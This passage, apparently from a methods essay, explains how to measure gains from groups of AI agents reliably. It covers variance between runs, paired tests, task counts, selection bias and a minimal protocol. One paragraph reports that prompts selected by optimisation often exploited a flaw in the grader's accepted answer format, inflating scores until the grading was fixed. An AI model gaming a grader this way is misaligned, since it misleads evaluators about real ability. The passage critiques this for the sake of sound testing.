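In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much a single agent's score varies by chance. They ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Two runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. Turning off the randomness in the model's choice of words didn't make the runs identical, and it cut one model's score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

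A group's score also varies from run to run. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) repeated tests of six-agent groups on 500 questions and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 2.1 points, as large as many of the gains under study. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of configurations finished in some runs but not in others. A tester who scores only the finished runs may therefore reward an organisation for failing to answer the hard questions.

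This luck is large compared with the differences researchers report. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 171 results from papers on automatically improving agents. Across these results, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the papers reported how much its scores varied. Zeng and colleagues calculate that confirming a lead that size takes 5 to 23 runs of each method, depending on the benchmark.

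More runs average out luck within each task, but they can't show whether the result would hold for other tasks, prompts or organisations, so the tester has to vary those too. The model version should stay fixed, which is difficult with a hosted model because its provider can update it without notice.

### Comparing results question by question

A tester can compare the group with the baseline more precisely by giving both the same questions and analysing the difference on each, because some questions are hard for everyone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis for any two systems. Suppose the group answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the baseline 65. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 6.6 points. If the tester pairs them, and only the group was right on ten questions and only the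 baseline on five, the standard error is 3.8 points. Without pairing, the tester would need about three times as many questions for the same precision.

Repeating a question provides less evidence about performance on other questions than adding a new one does. Suppose a tester runs 65 questions ten times each, and the differences from the same question have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for the effective number of agents, the 650 results provide as much evidence as about 118 independent ones. Clustering the errors by question accounts for this by treating all the results for one question as a single unit when calculating the standard error.

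The same applies to questions that share material. Miller gives the example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where clustering by passage tripled the standard error. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

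The number of agents doesn't count towards the sample size either. Ten thousand agents that work together on one problem produce one result.

### How many tasks it takes

Suppose a tester wants to detect an interaction gain of 5 points. On each task, the group and the baseline score 1 for success and 0 for failure. If they disagree on about a quarter of the tasks, the paired differences have a standard deviation s of about 0.5. Miller's formula for the number of tasks then becomes

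n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 784,

where δ is the gain to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms, so that if there is no gain, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test will detect a true 5-point gain four times in five.

Most of the tests described so far are much smaller. The table shows the smallest gain each could detect with the same reliability, assuming one run per task and a standard deviation of 0.5.

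| Test set | Tasks | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' checks of their 45% threshold | 20 | 31 points |
| HiddenBench | 65 | 17 points |
| DocSweep | 128 | 12 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 10 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 6 points |

Forwarding facts beat pass@n by 31 points on HiddenBench, a gain large enough to show that forwarding works even on a benchmark of this size. The benchmark is too small to show which of two good forwarding methods is better.

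He and colleagues got more precision than the table suggests because they averaged the majority vote over many draws of independent agents. Even so, sixteen 9B agents debating GPQA-Diamond questions scored 2.2 points above the vote, with a standard error of 1.6. The true difference could be from about −1 to +5 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful gain from debate.

Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks a test needs but increases the total number of runs, so it is mainly useful when good tasks are scarce. If half the variance in the paired differences comes from luck between runs, running every task four times reduces the requirement from 784 tasks to 490, but each side then needs 1,960 runs instead of 784.

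Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark. In the example behind this figure, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Correcting an arithmetic error lowers that to about 730. But the example also ignores random variation between runs, which would raise the number needed, so 1,000 is still sensible advice.

Showing that the gain is general takes still more tasks. Suppose copies gain 5 points on each of five kinds of task, and a tester runs 784 tasks of each kind. Each test has an 80% chance of detecting the gain, but all five will detect it only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Raising that to 80% takes about 1,350 tasks of each kind. For a gain of 10 points, about 340 of each would be enough.

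### Picking the best of twenty organisations

A tester who tries many organisations will tend to pick one that scored well by luck. Suppose twenty organisations are exactly as good as the baseline, and the tester tries each on 196 tasks. Each measured gain has a standard error of about 3.6 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the twenty will appear to beat the baseline by 6.7 points on average, and there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass a standard significance test.

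Zeng and colleagues observed this in programs that improve an agent by repeatedly rewriting its instructions and keeping the version that scores best. On command-line tasks, scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the process. When the researchers reran the chosen versions eight times per task, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. In a separate test, the usual method of choosing the higher-scoring of two versions picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance.

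Zeng and colleagues report that better versions did exist, but part of their evidence has the same weakness. The best of their 100 candidates beat the average by 8.3 points over 160 runs each, but luck could produce a lead of about that size even if all 100 were equally good. In another comparison that accounts for luck, they estimate that choosing the best candidate for each task adds about 3 points.

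Selection can also favour prompts that exploit a flaw in the scoring. Zeng and colleagues found that adding a single sentence to the original instructions reproduced a median of 90% of the larger reported gains, usually because the sentence specified the answer format that the grader accepted. After they repaired the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. An organisation's prompt may contain such a sentence too, so the separate agents should get the same advice about format.

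The remedy is to choose a candidate on one set of tasks and confirm its gain on another. When He and colleagues trained successive generations of agents, they ranked the candidates on a selection set, then compared the winner with the current generation on tasks that no earlier round had used. They replaced the current generation only if the gain exceeded a threshold, which happened in five of the eight rounds of the longer HiddenBench run.

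The threshold was stricter for planning problems than for the card game Hanabi. On planning problems, the gain had to be at least 1.645 standard errors, which a candidate with no real improvement would reach 5% of the time. In Hanabi, the gain only had to exceed one standard error, which such a candidate would do about 16% of the time. The last two Hanabi improvements were 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors, so the evidence for them is weak.

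Fresh tasks don't help if the tester then chooses among several ways of analysing them. Before looking at any results, the tester should write down the main measure, the statistical test, how to treat unfinished runs and when to stop collecting data.

### What a failure leaves open

A test can also miss an ability that the copies have. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 with each of two scaffolds, and it completed 63.5% of the software repairs with one and 34.9% with the other. A tester who had only the second scaffold would have measured a success rate nearly half below what the model achieved with the first.

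Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability that omits how testers elicited it "is really just a claim about a testing configuration." *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used larger token budgets but only one simple scaffold, so it describes its scores as a conservative lower bound. Groups of agents have many more settings than a single agent, so poor elicitation is likely to hide more of their ability.

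*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes measuring average performance from finding the most that agents can achieve. Only the average needs a large sample. To find the upper limit, testers can study a few cases closely and remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a website's check for robots. One verified success is enough to show that the copies can do a task, but a failure doesn't rule out that the same copies could do it if organised differently.

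A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there is no gain. To show that any gain is negligible, the tester has to decide in advance the largest gain that would count as negligible, then check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If that limit were 3 points, the GPQA-Diamond debate result would fail the check, because its interval extends to about 5 points.

### Testing the measure first

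A measure can also fail because it doesn't respond to what the tester wants to study. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of an online social network, most with 100 agents, and varied the agents' personalities. The agents posted and replied on the network, and each privately estimated certain quantities, such as national statistics, before and after having the chance to discuss them.

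Bin Tareaf specified two measures of collective intelligence in advance. Accuracy after discussion differed strongly between conditions, but the change in accuracy showed no detectable difference between them (F = 0.35, p = 0.995). F is the ratio of the variation between conditions to the variation within them, and is about 1 when the conditions have no effect.

The agents had hardly revised their private estimates, so the measure that did separate the conditions must have mostly picked up differences that existed before discussion. Someone who reported only accuracy after discussion could have credited the conversation with a result that the same agents would have produced separately.

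It is less clear whether the change measure found nothing because discussion had no effect on these agents' estimates or because the measure couldn't have detected an effect. The announcements of these tasks and a hidden-profile task drew about 35 replies per run, which suggests that some agents had the chance to learn from each other. A positive control, where the tester creates an effect that the measure ought to detect, would help settle the question. The tester could post the correct figure with a trustworthy source in some societies and see whether the measure rises.

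A null test instead compares two samples that don't differ. He and colleagues split their independent agents into two halves and graded one half against the other as if it were a group. A measure that finds an interaction gain in this test is faulty, because the agents never exchanged messages.

The tasks must also leave room for scores to rise or fall. In Bin Tareaf's hidden-profile task, agents chose the better of two candidates only about 12% of the time under every condition, and with another model they almost never did. With scores that low, it is hard to tell which condition is worse. Bin Tareaf screened the estimation questions for this problem beforehand and kept 6 of 14. One rejected question was about the population of Kenya. Every agent gave the same, nearly correct estimate, so averaging their answers could not help.

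The study also shows why a test needs varied material. With two discussion topics, raising a personality trait produced 10 statistically significant effects and lowering one produced none. Bin Tareaf reported this difference as a finding, but withdrew it after repeating the experiment with six topics, when raising traits produced 17 significant effects and lowering them produced 14.

### A minimal protocol

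Fan and colleagues compare the group with a single agent on an equal budget, and they also require the group's advantage to persist. The protocol below adds the other comparisons needed to claim that copies are collectively superhuman.

1. Set the token budget and run the baselines: one copy, one copy with the whole budget, and separate copies scored by majority vote and by pass@n. Give them the same tools and as much tuning as the group.
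2. Choose at least five kinds of task, including some that agents can divide and some that they can't. Check each measure with a null test and a positive control.
3. Try a range of organisations on a search set of tasks, and keep a list of everything tried. Choose one organisation for all kinds of task, or state in advance that each kind may have its own.
4. Recruit the human teams named in the claim and give them the same tasks, with their time, tools and pay stated.
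5. Repeat some tasks several times to measure the luck between runs, then calculate how many tasks the final test needs. Fix the model version and write down the analysis.
6. Run the chosen organisation, the baselines and the human teams once on fresh tasks. Pair the results by task and cluster the errors by question. If the tester can afford only a few human tasks, the comparison with people will detect only a large lead.
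7. Before the final run, state which results would count against the claim. For a claimed interaction gain of at least 5 points on every kind of task, one kind where the whole confidence interval lies below 5 is enough to refute it. An interval that includes 5 leaves the claim unsettled. The claim to be superhuman fails if the human teams reliably do as well or better, however much the copies gain from working together.
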